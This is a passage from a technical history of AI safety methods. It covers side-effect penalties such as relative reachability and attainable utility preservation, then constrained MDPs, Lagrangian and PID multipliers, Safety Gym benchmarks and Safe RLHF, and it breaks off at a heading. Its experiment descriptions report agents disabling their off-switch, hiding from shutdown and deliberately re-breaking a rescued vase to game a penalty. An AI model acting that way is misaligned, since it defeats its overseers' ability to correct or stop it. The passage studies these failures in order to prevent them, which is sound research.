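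*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) first considers penalizing the distance *d*(*sᵢ*, *s*₀) between the present state *sᵢ* and the initial state *s*₀. It calls this approach very naive because the agent would resist every change to its surroundings, including natural changes and those made by people. For example, a robot penalized for any change to an office since nine o'clock would have a reason to stop the staff from eating their lunch.

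The 1994 constraints also compare later states with the starting one. This was harmless in Weld and Etzioni's setting, where only the agent changes anything. When other people can also act, the constraints have the same defect as the distance penalty, and Weld and Etzioni describe much the same behavior in their remarks about annoyed users.

Amodei and colleagues then suggested comparing the future under the agent's policy with the future under a passive policy, such as standing still, so that changes that would have happened anyway cancel out. Passivity is hard to define, though, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do a good deal of damage. Amodei and colleagues proposed starting instead from a policy already known to be safe and improving on it, and noted that this resembles reachability analysis in control. The result also depends on how the designer measures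 distance, which can determine whether a spinning fan counts as constantly changing.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated two choices that the earlier discussion had run together. One is the *baseline*, the state with which to compare the present one. The other is the measure of deviation from it. At each step the agent receives

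*r*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*) − β *d*(*sₜ*₊₁; *s′ₜ*₊₁),

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s′* is the baseline state, *d* is the deviation and β sets how much side effects count.

They tested the choices in gridworlds, small simulated rooms made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. An agent with a relative reachability penalty that uses the starting state as its baseline takes the sushi off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once the customer eats the sushi. This agent scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best possible result, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

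Comparing the current state with a world in which the agent never acted solves the sushi problem but creates another. In one experiment, an agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this by comparing each action with doing nothing for just that step, a baseline they credit to Turner and colleagues.

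For the deviation, the simplest measure is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. But any irreversible action then brings the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase may as well break a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages over all the states that have become harder to reach:

*d*(*s*; *s′*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0).

Here |*S*| is the number of states, the sum runs over every state *x*, and *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can reach *x* from *s*. In the simplest version for a predictable world, *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can reach *x* from *s* and 0 otherwise.

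Suppose a room has two vases that the agent can break but not mend. There are four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. All four are reachable from the first state. Breaking one vase puts two states out of reach, for a relative reachability penalty of 0.5, and breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. The simpler measure gives 1 in both cases. However, each further vase broken adds only half as much to the relative reachability penalty as the one before. In a room with more vases, breaking *k* of them gives a penalty of 1 − (1/2)*ᵏ*, so the tenth adds less than 0.001.

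In the experiments, relative reachability with the stepwise baseline avoided the sushi and vase problems, and also kept the agent from pushing a box into a corner where it would be stuck. Calculating it exactly requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other, which is impractical for anything much larger than a gridworld. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that doing nothing can be a poor baseline. If a car's driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills, so a driving agent would get no penalty for spilling the coffee itself.

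### Attainable utility preservation

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) measured side effects by the goals an agent can still achieve, rather than the states it can still reach. A designer who gives the agent the wrong reward can correct the reward later, but only if the agent hasn't already broken something that the right reward depends on. Since nobody knows the right reward in advance, the agent preserves its ability to pursue a set of other rewards, called *auxiliary* rewards.

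For each auxiliary reward *Rᵢ*, let *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) be the most reward of that kind the agent can expect if it takes action *a* now and pursues only *Rᵢ* from then on. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|,

and the agent maximizes

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*),

where Scale(*s*) is usually the sum of the *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅), and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

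Suppose a robot that waits could go on to collect 4, 3 and 3 from three auxiliary rewards, which makes Scale 10. If taking a shortcut that knocks over a vase would change these figures to 4, 0 and 2, Penalty is 4, and with λ = 0.67 the robot loses about 0.27. If a detour would change them only to 4, 2.9 and 2.9, it loses about 0.01. The robot therefore goes around the vase unless the shortcut earns at least 0.25 more reward than the detour.

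The penalty covers gains as well as losses, which discourages the robot from hiding when it is about to be switched off. Hiding would keep its ability to pursue every auxiliary reward, whereas doing nothing would end that ability. Hiding therefore counts as a gain, which a penalty for losses alone would not discourage.

Turner and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary learning agent and with an earlier form of relative reachability in five gridworlds. The version of their method in this table used a perfect model of the world to look several steps ahead.

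| The agent should avoid | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

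A model-free version failed the off-switch test. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalized gains in reachability as well as losses, so the table doesn't show that measuring side effects by goals works better than measuring them by states.

Most surprisingly, the auxiliary rewards were random. They had no deliberate connection to crates or people, yet five were enough in the crate test. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal is closely tied to the ability to achieve others. For example, a broken machine in a factory makes almost any goal there harder to achieve.

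Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain cells, and its side effects are the damage it does to green cells, which its reward ignores. A single auxiliary reward, learned from random exploration, was enough to reduce this damage. In an easy building task, the agent did 28 percent as much damage as an ordinary agent. In a harder one, where new cells appeared at random, it did 39 percent as much damage and earned 11 percent more reward. The gains were smaller elsewhere, and in a task about removing cells the agent prevented only a quarter of the damage.

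They also tested a penalty on distance from the starting state, much like the one Amodei and colleagues had called naive. Where little changed without the agent, the penalty limited side effects well, and in two tasks it did so better than attainable utility preservation, though the agent earned less reward. Where cells appeared at random, the agent moved erratically and usually earned no reward. So comparing with the starting state works reasonably well in a world like Weld and Etzioni's, but fails in one that changes a lot on its own.

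The choice of baseline is still unsettled. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues give an agent extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks later, but only tasks that would have been possible had it done nothing. Under their formal definition, an agent has an incentive to interfere if, with no task to do, some other policy would earn more of the extra reward than the default policy. They prove that their method removes this incentive in deterministic environments.

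They also came to oppose the stepwise baseline. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so a stepwise comparison gives the agent no reason to close it, whereas a comparison with a world in which the agent never left the house does.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation from *Q*-values to arbitrary scoring functions. Its method adjusts λ while the agent runs, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for setting thresholds with a known error rate. This guarantees a limit on how often bad outcomes occur in the long run. The extension could make attainable utility preservation more practical for agents built on language models, whose *Q*-values for a set of auxiliary goals would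 be hard to calculate.

### What changes when nobody writes the list

The clearest difference between the 1994 method and the later ones is that a person must tell Weld and Etzioni's agent what to protect. The formulas for relative reachability and attainable utility preservation don't include a list of things to protect, such as vases or files.

Under a reachability penalty, the softbot incurs only a small penalty for deleting a file with a copy on tape, because it can restore the file. Deleting the only copy incurs a larger one, because the softbot can no longer reach any state that contains the file. The penalty therefore reproduces the exception for backed-up files, which Weld and Etzioni had to write into their constraint. But it is the same for the only copy of a junk file as for the only copy of a thesis. With dont-disturb, the user could leave junk files out of the constraint.

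A large enough reward can always outweigh a penalty, but not a dont-disturb constraint. Krakovna and colleagues preferred penalties because some tasks require some damage. An agent that must always be able to return to its starting state can never make an omelette, because it can't unbreak the eggs. Weld and Etzioni also used the omelette proverb and asked how many eggs to break. They suggested a third kind of constraint that would make the agent use as little of a valuable resource as possible. But the agent might have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least, which was their original objection to utility functions.

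Both lines of work use reversibility. Weld and Etzioni relied on it to make tidying up easy. Later researchers rewarded agents for being able to return to the starting state, and in the 2020 paper Krakovna and colleagues showed that this is a special case of their own method, with only one future task. The reward worked when the agent could reach its goal without doing anything irreversible. When a task required the agent to collect coins, which then disappeared, the agent lost the reward whatever it did, so it had no reason to avoid other irreversible actions, such as pushing boxes against walls.

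### Planners return to the problem

Planning researchers returned to side effects after AI safety researchers had made the subject popular. In 2021, Klassen and McIlraith formalized several versions of the problem for classical planning in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, and also considered environments shared by several independent agents. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues studied shared environments again in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), and defined negative side effects by how they affect other agents' ability to act. Their conference slides open with the vase example from *Concrete Problems*.

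*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022) translates the problem of avoiding side effects into one that existing planners can solve, by attaching a penalty to each side effect and searching for the plan with the lowest total penalty. Its technical appendix proves three such translations correct. One aims to preserve facts about the world, another the policies that other agents follow, and the third the goals that other agents can reach. The differences matter if, for example, a truck leaks oil on its way to a factory and animals can't cross the squares it has driven over. A planner that only counts changed facts would minimize the number of oily squares. One that protects goals might take a longer route so that an animal can still get where it needs to go.

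*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) notes that, with few exceptions, recent work on side effects used Markov decision processes or similar models, and poses the problem as a challenge for planners. Other planning work stayed closer to the 1994 work. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (2022), Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues studied plans during which a given condition must never become true. Someone must supply the condition, but their planner learns from its search which states lead unavoidably to it.

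*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) addresses the mud problem, in which the agent's model omits the damage. Every practical model leaves something out, so the paper's agent learns about the missing effects from human feedback.

Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, have people label whole runs of an agent by how bad the side effects were. A neural network learns to predict the labels, and a constrained Markov decision process limits how often each kind of bad run may occur. Labeling still requires people to recognize damage when they see it, but without having to predict it. Low, Kumar and Sanner argue that logical specifications don't suit this problem because people can't write a rule about an effect they didn't foresee. Their objection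 to logical specifications also applies to dont-disturb.

### The citation record

Amodei and colleagues cite Weld and Etzioni under related efforts near the end of their paper, in a paragraph on other calls for safety research, rather than in their section on side effects. In one sentence, they describe the 1994 paper as a proposal to look for ways to formalize Asimov's first law, focused mainly on classical planning. They don't mention that it contains a method for avoiding side effects. Earlier in their paper, they say that less prior work exists on side effects and reward hacking than on safe exploration and distributional shift, where systems meet conditions unlike those in their training.

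That comparison may well be right, but Weld and Etzioni's paper also cited earlier work, including research by Wilensky and Luria on conflicts between goals and by Hammond and colleagues on plans for cleaning up. A reader who followed those references would have found more precedents.

None of the four main papers from 2018 to 2020 cites Weld and Etzioni.

| Work | Cites Weld and Etzioni? | Cites Altman's book on constrained Markov decision processes? | Cites work on the frame problem? |
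| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei and colleagues (2016) | Yes, under related efforts | No | Yes |
| Krakovna and colleagues (2018) | No | No | Yes |
| Turner and colleagues (2019) | No | Yes | No |
| Turner and colleagues (2020) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Krakovna and colleagues (2020) | No | No | Yes |

So most of these researchers knew that classical AI had faced a related difficulty. They cited the frame problem, which is the problem of describing everything an action leaves unchanged. Weld and Etzioni's paper is closer to their subject, because it is about making an agent leave things unchanged.

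Turner and colleagues cite Altman in both papers to explain why they don't use constraints. In the 2019 paper they write that one may not be able to specify all the relevant constraints, and in the 2020 paper that listing them exhaustively is difficult. Either would be an equally good reason not to use dont-disturb.

### Is it a rediscovery?

The 1994 paper easily passes the priority test, but its result on the test of sameness is mixed. Dont-disturb carries over fairly easily to a Markov decision process, as a ban on any action that might break a protected condition. The assumption that somebody has listed those conditions doesn't carry over, because Amodei and colleagues wanted a method that works without a list, which Weld and Etzioni did not have. The assumption that only the agent changes the world also fails, and much of the work on baselines since 2016 deals with the consequences.

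Amodei and colleagues clearly knew of Weld and Etzioni's paper, since they cite it, but nothing in their discussion of side effects draws on its method. It's harder to say what the later researchers knew. Three of the four later papers cite *Concrete Problems*, but it mentions Weld and Etzioni in a single sentence near the end, and the later researchers wouldn't have learned from that sentence that the two had worked on the same problem.

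Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation answer a question that the 1994 method left open, so they are not rediscoveries of it. Relative reachability is better described as an adaptation of earlier work on reachability in control and on safe exploration, which Krakovna and colleagues credit, explaining why they changed it. The nearest thing to a rediscovery is the warning that an agent protecting the status quo will get in other people's way. Weld and Etzioni had already published a version of this warning, which Amodei and colleagues did not mention when they gave their own. Amodei and colleagues made the point in only two sentences, however, so citing the earlier version would have saved them little work.

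The 1994 paper might still have improved the later experiments. None of the four papers tests an agent with a handwritten list of things to protect, so they don't show how much protection is lost, or how much work is saved, by omitting the list. Weld and Etzioni's ranking also suggests combining absolute constraints for the few things a user can name with a general penalty for everything else, which none of the four papers tries.

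## Constraints and penalties, from operations research to language models

The side-effect penalties of 2018 to 2020 each have a weight, written β or λ, which the designer must choose. If the weight is too small, the agent breaks things, and if it is too large, the agent does nothing useful. Since the 1960s, operations researchers had been working on an alternative in which the designer sets a limit on the damage and derives the right weight from that limit. AI safety researchers borrowed this idea openly, usually citing the standard textbook, but they didn't use another result from the same research that would probably have been useful in 2017.

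### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is a Markov decision process with one or more *costs* and a limit on each. Each step has costs as well as a reward. If *J*(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π and *C*(π) is its expected total cost, the problem with a single cost is to

maximize *J*(π) subject to *C*(π) ≤ *d*,

where *d* is the limit. For the delivery robot, the cost could be 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. A limit of 0.05 would then allow an average of one fall in 20 trips.

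Alan Manne showed in 1960 how to solve Markov decision processes by linear programming, which makes it easy to add constraints. Cyrus Derman and Morton Klein studied constrained problems of this kind in 1965, and Derman and Arthur Veinott published a short paper called *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* in 1972. Most AI safety researchers cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) credits Altman with introducing the framework, although it is about three decades older than his book.

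Small CMDPs have an exact solution. The trick is to search over *state-action frequencies* instead of policies. Let *x*(*s*, *a*) be the expected number of times the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, with later steps counting for less if the problem has a discount factor γ below 1. The problem becomes:

maximize Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) *r*(*s*, *a*)

subject to Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) *c*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *d*,

Σₐ *x*(*s*, *a*) = ρ(*s*) + γ Σ *P*(*s* | *s′*, *a′*) *x*(*s′*, *a′*) for every state *s*, and *x*(*s*, *a*) ≥ 0.

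Here *r* and *c* are the reward and cost of a step, and ρ(*s*) is the probability of starting in state *s*. The long condition ensures that the agent acts in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there. Everything is linear in *x*, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly unless there are very many states. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) explains how to turn the solution into a policy: the probability of action *a* in state *s* is *x*(*s*, *a*) divided by the sum of the frequencies of all actions in *s*.

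### An example with two actions

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. One has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the other has neither. The expected cost must not exceed 0.3.

If *p* is the probability of the first action, both the expected reward and the expected cost equal *p*. The linear program is to maximize *p* subject to *p* ≤ 0.3, so the best policy takes the first action 30 percent of the time. No deterministic policy does as well, because always taking the first action breaks the limit and never taking it yields no reward.

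Suppose the designer instead drops the limit and subtracts a fixed penalty of λ per unit of cost. The first action is worth 1 − λ and the second is worth 0. With λ = 0.9 the agent always takes the first action, and with λ = 1.1 it never does. With λ = 1 both actions are worth 0, so the penalized reward doesn't favor taking the first action 30 percent of the time over any other frequency.

The number 1 is still meaningful because it is the *Lagrange multiplier* of the constraint, the penalty weight at which the penalized problem and the constrained one have the same best value. For any weight λ, the most the agent can get from reward − λ × (cost − 0.3) is 1 − 0.7λ when λ is below 1 and 0.3λ when it is above. This maximum is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.3, the best reward within the limit. However, knowing the correct weight isn't enough to determine the policy.

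The delivery robot has the same problem. The shortcut was worth 7 points and the corridor 5, and the robot falls on one shortcut trip in ten. If the limit is 0.05 falls per trip, the robot should take the shortcut on half its trips, which earns 6 points on average. But if the limit is replaced by a penalty of less than 20 points per fall, the robot always takes the shortcut and exceeds 0.05 falls per trip. If the penalty is more than 20, it always takes the corridor and earns one point less per trip than it could within the limit.

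Optimal policies need only limited randomness. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024), a paper on assigning patients to treatments, derives from Altman's theorems that the number of constraints bounds the number of random choices. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) similarly shows that with *N* constraints, some mixture of *N* + 1 stationary policies is optimal. In the example, *N* is 1 and the two policies are "always" and "never". Kushwaha and colleagues associate randomization with having several constraints, but one constraint is evidently enough.

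The best policy chooses at random whether to do something dangerous because the limit applies to the *expected* cost. This restricts the average over many trips, so any single trip can still go badly. Limits that must hold at every moment need other methods.

### Adjusting the price during learning

A learning agent usually has no model to put into a linear program, and a neural network policy would have far too many states anyway. The usual approach is to learn the policy and the price together. Each round has three steps:

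1. Run the current policy and estimate its expected cost, *C*.
2. Change the price to λ + α(*C* − *d*), or to zero if that is negative. The number α sets how fast the price moves.
3. Improve the policy a little on the penalized reward, *r* − λ*c*.

The penalty weight λ rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. Researchers call this a Lagrangian or primal-dual method. It often oscillates, as the two-action example shows. The penalized reward in that example is *p*(1 − λ), which has slope 1 − λ in *p*, so let *p* change by that amount in each round. The example uses α = 1 and starts with *p* = 0.5 and λ at its correct value.

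| Round | Price λ | Probability of the first action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The frequency and the penalty weight return to their starting values after six rounds, and the cycle repeats forever. The policy reaches the correct frequency in round 1, but by then the penalty weight has risen to 1.2, which keeps pushing the frequency down. The weight returns to 1 only after the agent has spent some time below the limit. The frequency averages exactly 0.3 over a full cycle, but the policy breaks the limit in a third of the rounds.

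The multiplier is a running total of past violations. Control engineers call a correction based on such a total *integral control*, and Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) pointed out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the multiplier update is an instance of it. In their plots of a simulated robot's training, the multiplier lags a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

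John Platt and Alan Barr had already worked out the mathematics in 1988, for neural networks that solve constrained problems. As Stooke and colleagues recount, Platt and Barr showed that the solution and multiplier together follow the equation of a weight on a spring, with friction that comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. In the two-action example both are straight lines, so there is no friction and the swings never die down.

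### A more elaborate replacement

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) designed the method in *Constrained Policy Optimization* to eliminate the oscillating multipliers and keep every policy within the limit during training, since a robot that learns in the real world can do damage before training is over. At each update, the method uses recent experience to build local approximations of the reward and the constrained quantity. It then looks for the best policy that meets the limit according to those approximations and stays within a trust region, a small neighborhood around the current policy. It computes the multipliers from scratch each time, so no running total builds up.

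The method comes with a bound on how badly an update can break the limit:

*C*(new policy) ≤ *d* + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where δ is the size of the trust region and ε measures how much one step of the new policy can change the expected cost in the worst state. The bound is correct but often too loose to be of use. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows an excess of 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, an agent that pays it at every single step has a discounted total of only 100.

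The experiments were more encouraging. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated point, a four-legged ant and a simple humanoid. In one task, the robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. In another, they collected apples and had to avoid bombs. The new method brought unsafe behavior almost directly to the permitted limit. An ordinary multiplier method with the same trust region usually reached the limit eventually but overshot it first. Under that method, the ant stayed within the limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its unsafe behavior increased faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a very high multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations in the point tasks, but it could also cut the reward substantially.

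Achiam and colleagues also tried fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50. In the circle task, the ant maximized its reward but incurred enormous costs with a penalty of 1, while with a penalty of 5 it avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward. This is the same all-or-nothing behavior as in the two-action example, although difficulties in learning may have contributed to it.

### The 2019 benchmark

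Two years later, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) compared the methods in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and found that the older approach was better at keeping unsafe behavior within limits. They used Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that OpenAI released in November 2019. Its 18 environments with constraints combine three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. The robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without entering hazardous areas or touching fragile objects. The layout changes in every episode, so a robot can't memorize a safe route.

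The limit was 25 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode. Ray and colleagues ran each method three times in each environment and scored the results relative to unconstrained PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. TRPO is a similar standard method.

| Method | Reward | Violation of the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
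| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

Constrained policy optimization removed only about 40 percent of the violation, while the multiplier methods removed nearly all of it. Ray and colleagues, who included Achiam, wrote that this contradicts the 2017 result from Achiam and colleagues. They attributed the method's weaker performance to errors in its local approximations and inferred that the new environments were harder than those in the earlier paper.

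The comparison has weaknesses. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and left out a component of the 2017 method that predicts failures. The omission probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the method came close to meeting its limits without that component in 2017. Ray and colleagues also rank any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it. Constrained policy optimization earned more than twice as much reward as the multiplier methods, so somebody with a softer limit might prefer it. None of the constrained methods did well with the four-legged robot. The multiplier methods earned 0 and 5 percent of the unconstrained reward, and constrained policy optimization broke the limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO.

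Ray and colleagues also gave reasons to prefer limits to fixed penalties. A designer who wants at most 25 unsafe steps cannot work out the matching penalty before training. Even a penalty that produces a safe final policy doesn't ensure safety during training.

They also considered an objection from AI alignment research that constraints may only move the problem of specifying what people want, because somebody still has to write the cost function. They answered that researchers can learn costs from human judgments, just as they learn rewards. They also expected costs to carry over between tasks better than rewards do, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. This was conjecture at the time, but learning costs from human judgments soon became a method for training chatbots.

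### Adding two terms from control engineering

The benchmark gave researchers a reason to repair the multiplier method instead of replacing it. Integral control is only one part of the most widely used controller in engineering, the PID controller. "P" stands for proportional and "D" for derivative. The proportional part responds to the present error, the integral part to the accumulated error, and the derivative part to how fast the error is changing. Stooke and colleagues set the price in the same way:

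λ = *K*ₚ(*C* − *d*) + *K*ᵢ*I* + *K*_D × (recent increase in *C*),

where *I* is the running total of *C* − *d*. Both λ and *I* stay at or above zero, and the derivative term counts only increases in cost, so that it never holds back an improvement. With *K*ₚ and *K*_D at zero, this is the ordinary multiplier update.

In the two-action example, a proportional term is enough to stop the cycle. Starting from the same point, with *K*ᵢ = 1 and *K*ₚ = 0.5, the probability of the first action goes from 0.5 to 0.2, 0.15, 0.28, 0.36, 0.34 and 0.29, and its swings around 0.3 keep shrinking. In the spring analogy, the proportional term adds friction. The price starts to fall as soon as the cost does, before the running total comes down.

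Stooke and colleagues tested the method in four Safety Gym environments, running each setting four times. In one hard task for the four-legged robot, they set limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 unsafe steps. The ordinary update oscillated. Adding a proportional term with *K*ₚ = 1 damped the oscillations while keeping the reward high, and a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the same task.

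A faster integral term alone also reduced the oscillations, but at *K*ᵢ = 0.1, λ jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Adding a proportional term reduced total violations in all four environments for every *K*ᵢ below 0.1, so the designer can choose *K*ᵢ less carefully. There are more settings to choose, though, and Stooke and colleagues chose them by hand.

Stooke and colleagues also dealt with the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the correct penalty multiplier λ becomes ten times as large, and a controller tuned for the old scale responds too weakly. They rescaled the two parts of the update to have equal size at λ = 1. Learning then went almost identically whether they divided the rewards by ten, left them unchanged or multiplied them by ten.

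*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) adopts the PID update, which it credits to Stooke and colleagues, but changes the integral term. When the limit is tight and the first policy is unsafe, the running total of violations can grow very large early in training. The paper replaces this total with a weighted average of recent violations. This stops the growth but gives up the main benefit of the integral term, which, as Stooke and colleagues had noted, is that it removes lasting violations. Once training settles down, the weighted average equals the current violation, so the penalty weight can stay positive only if some violation remains, though large values of *K*ₚ and *K*ᵢ can make that violation small.

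Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes constrained policy optimization, then the benchmark that exposed its limits, then the small change to an older method that worked better. Achiam ends the thesis by warning that AI safety will waste a great deal of effort "reinventing the wheel" if it ignores other engineering fields. He was thinking mainly of hazard analysis and safety reviews in fields like nuclear and aerospace engineering, but the warning also applies fairly well to this history.

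### Helpfulness as reward, harm as cost

Training a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) involves a similar conflict between reward and safety. If someone asks how to commit a crime, a thorough answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so an annotator choosing the better answer must weigh helpfulness against harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead had annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and mark each answer as safe or unsafe using 14 categories of harm. Annotators agreed with each other 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety, compared with 62 percent when they gave a single overall ranking.

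Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the safety data. The cost model gives a positive score to answers that it classes as harmful and a negative score to the rest. Training then maximizes the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit, with a multiplier that changes by the rule

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ*C*,

where *C* is a moving average of the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive. Otherwise this is the familiar integral update, and averaging the cost over time adds some delay, which tends to make feedback loops less stable.

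Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. The share of harmful answers on their test questions, as judged by people, fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent. Helpfulness rose by about 364 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players, and harmlessness rose by about 238. These large gains can't all be due to the multiplier, because each round also added new human judgments, and from the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find questions that it still handled badly.

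The best evidence on the multiplier itself comes from comparing it with fixed penalties of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The smallest and largest penalties improved results on one goal but worsened them on the other. GPT-4 judged the answers and rated penalties of 1 and 2 better than these extremes, but worse than the adjustable multiplier.

This result is a little surprising, because the textbook argument against fixed penalties applies only partly to language models. Training from human feedback usually also penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior. Suppose the agent in the two-action example originally takes each action half the time, and this extra penalty has a weight of 0.1.[^kl] The best probability of the first action is then 1 / (1 + *e*^((λ − 1)/0.1)). It changes smoothly with the price:

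| Fixed penalty λ | Best probability of the first action |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 73% |
| 1.0 | 50% |
| 1.085 | 30% |
| 1.2 | 12% |

So some fixed penalty meets the limit exactly, but the designer has to find it to within a few percent. If an adjustable penalty settles at a certain value, a fixed penalty of that value should have the same optimum. Dai and colleagues' method may have outperformed the fixed penalties because the best value lay between the ones they tried, for instance at 1.4, or because varying the penalty during training helps. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

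Dai and colleagues also settled for a weaker limit than they had wanted. They first stated the problem with a limit on every answer to every question, but that is hard to achieve by reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. In the later rounds, this average had to be at most −3. Suppose 90 percent of a model's answers have a cost of −10 and the other 10 percent have a cost of +10. The average is −8, which is within the limit even though one answer in ten is harmful. The delivery robot's cost doesn't have this problem, because a fall has a cost of 1 and a safe trip can't have a cost below 0 to offset it.

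### Methods since Safe RLHF

Several later methods keep the constrained problem but change how they solve it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same alternating updates for models that handle images as well as text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model produces its answer. That paper also describes three other successors. SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, and HC-RLHF (2025) requires the limit to hold with high confidence. RAD (2026) compares whole distributions of cost, which could help when averages hide harmful answers.

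According to its title, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to fixed penalties. A fixed penalty can avoid the all-or-nothing problem if it applies only to the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit. Optimization researchers have studied such penalties since the 1960s. In the two-action example, the agent would maximize *p* − ν × max(0, *p* − 0.3), and any ν above 1 makes the best *p* exactly 30 percent. The designer still has to make ν large enough but doesn't have to find a precise value.

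Outside language models, *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on the 2017 method, even though that method performed poorly in the benchmark. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) list constrained optimization, red teaming and sandboxing among the ways to reduce risks from agents built on language models.

| Work | How it sets the price of a violation | Older work it cites |
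| --- | --- | --- |
| Achiam and colleagues (2017) | Computes it afresh at each update | Altman |
| Ray and colleagues (2019) | Adjusts it during training | Altman |
| Stooke and colleagues (2020) | Adjusts it with a PID controller | Altman, Platt and Barr, a PID reference and others |
| Dai and colleagues (2023) | Adjusts it during training | Altman, Bertsekas on optimization |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) | Uses a fixed penalty | Altman, Bertsekas on optimization |

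Setting a fixed weight by hand was still common when *Safe RLHF* appeared. Dai and colleagues say that some earlier methods for combining several goals, including the one behind Meta's Llama 2, required it. An adjustable weight still requires manual choices. Dai and colleagues set the limit, the starting weight and the speed of adjustment by hand, and changed all three between the first and second rounds.

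### Applying the four tests

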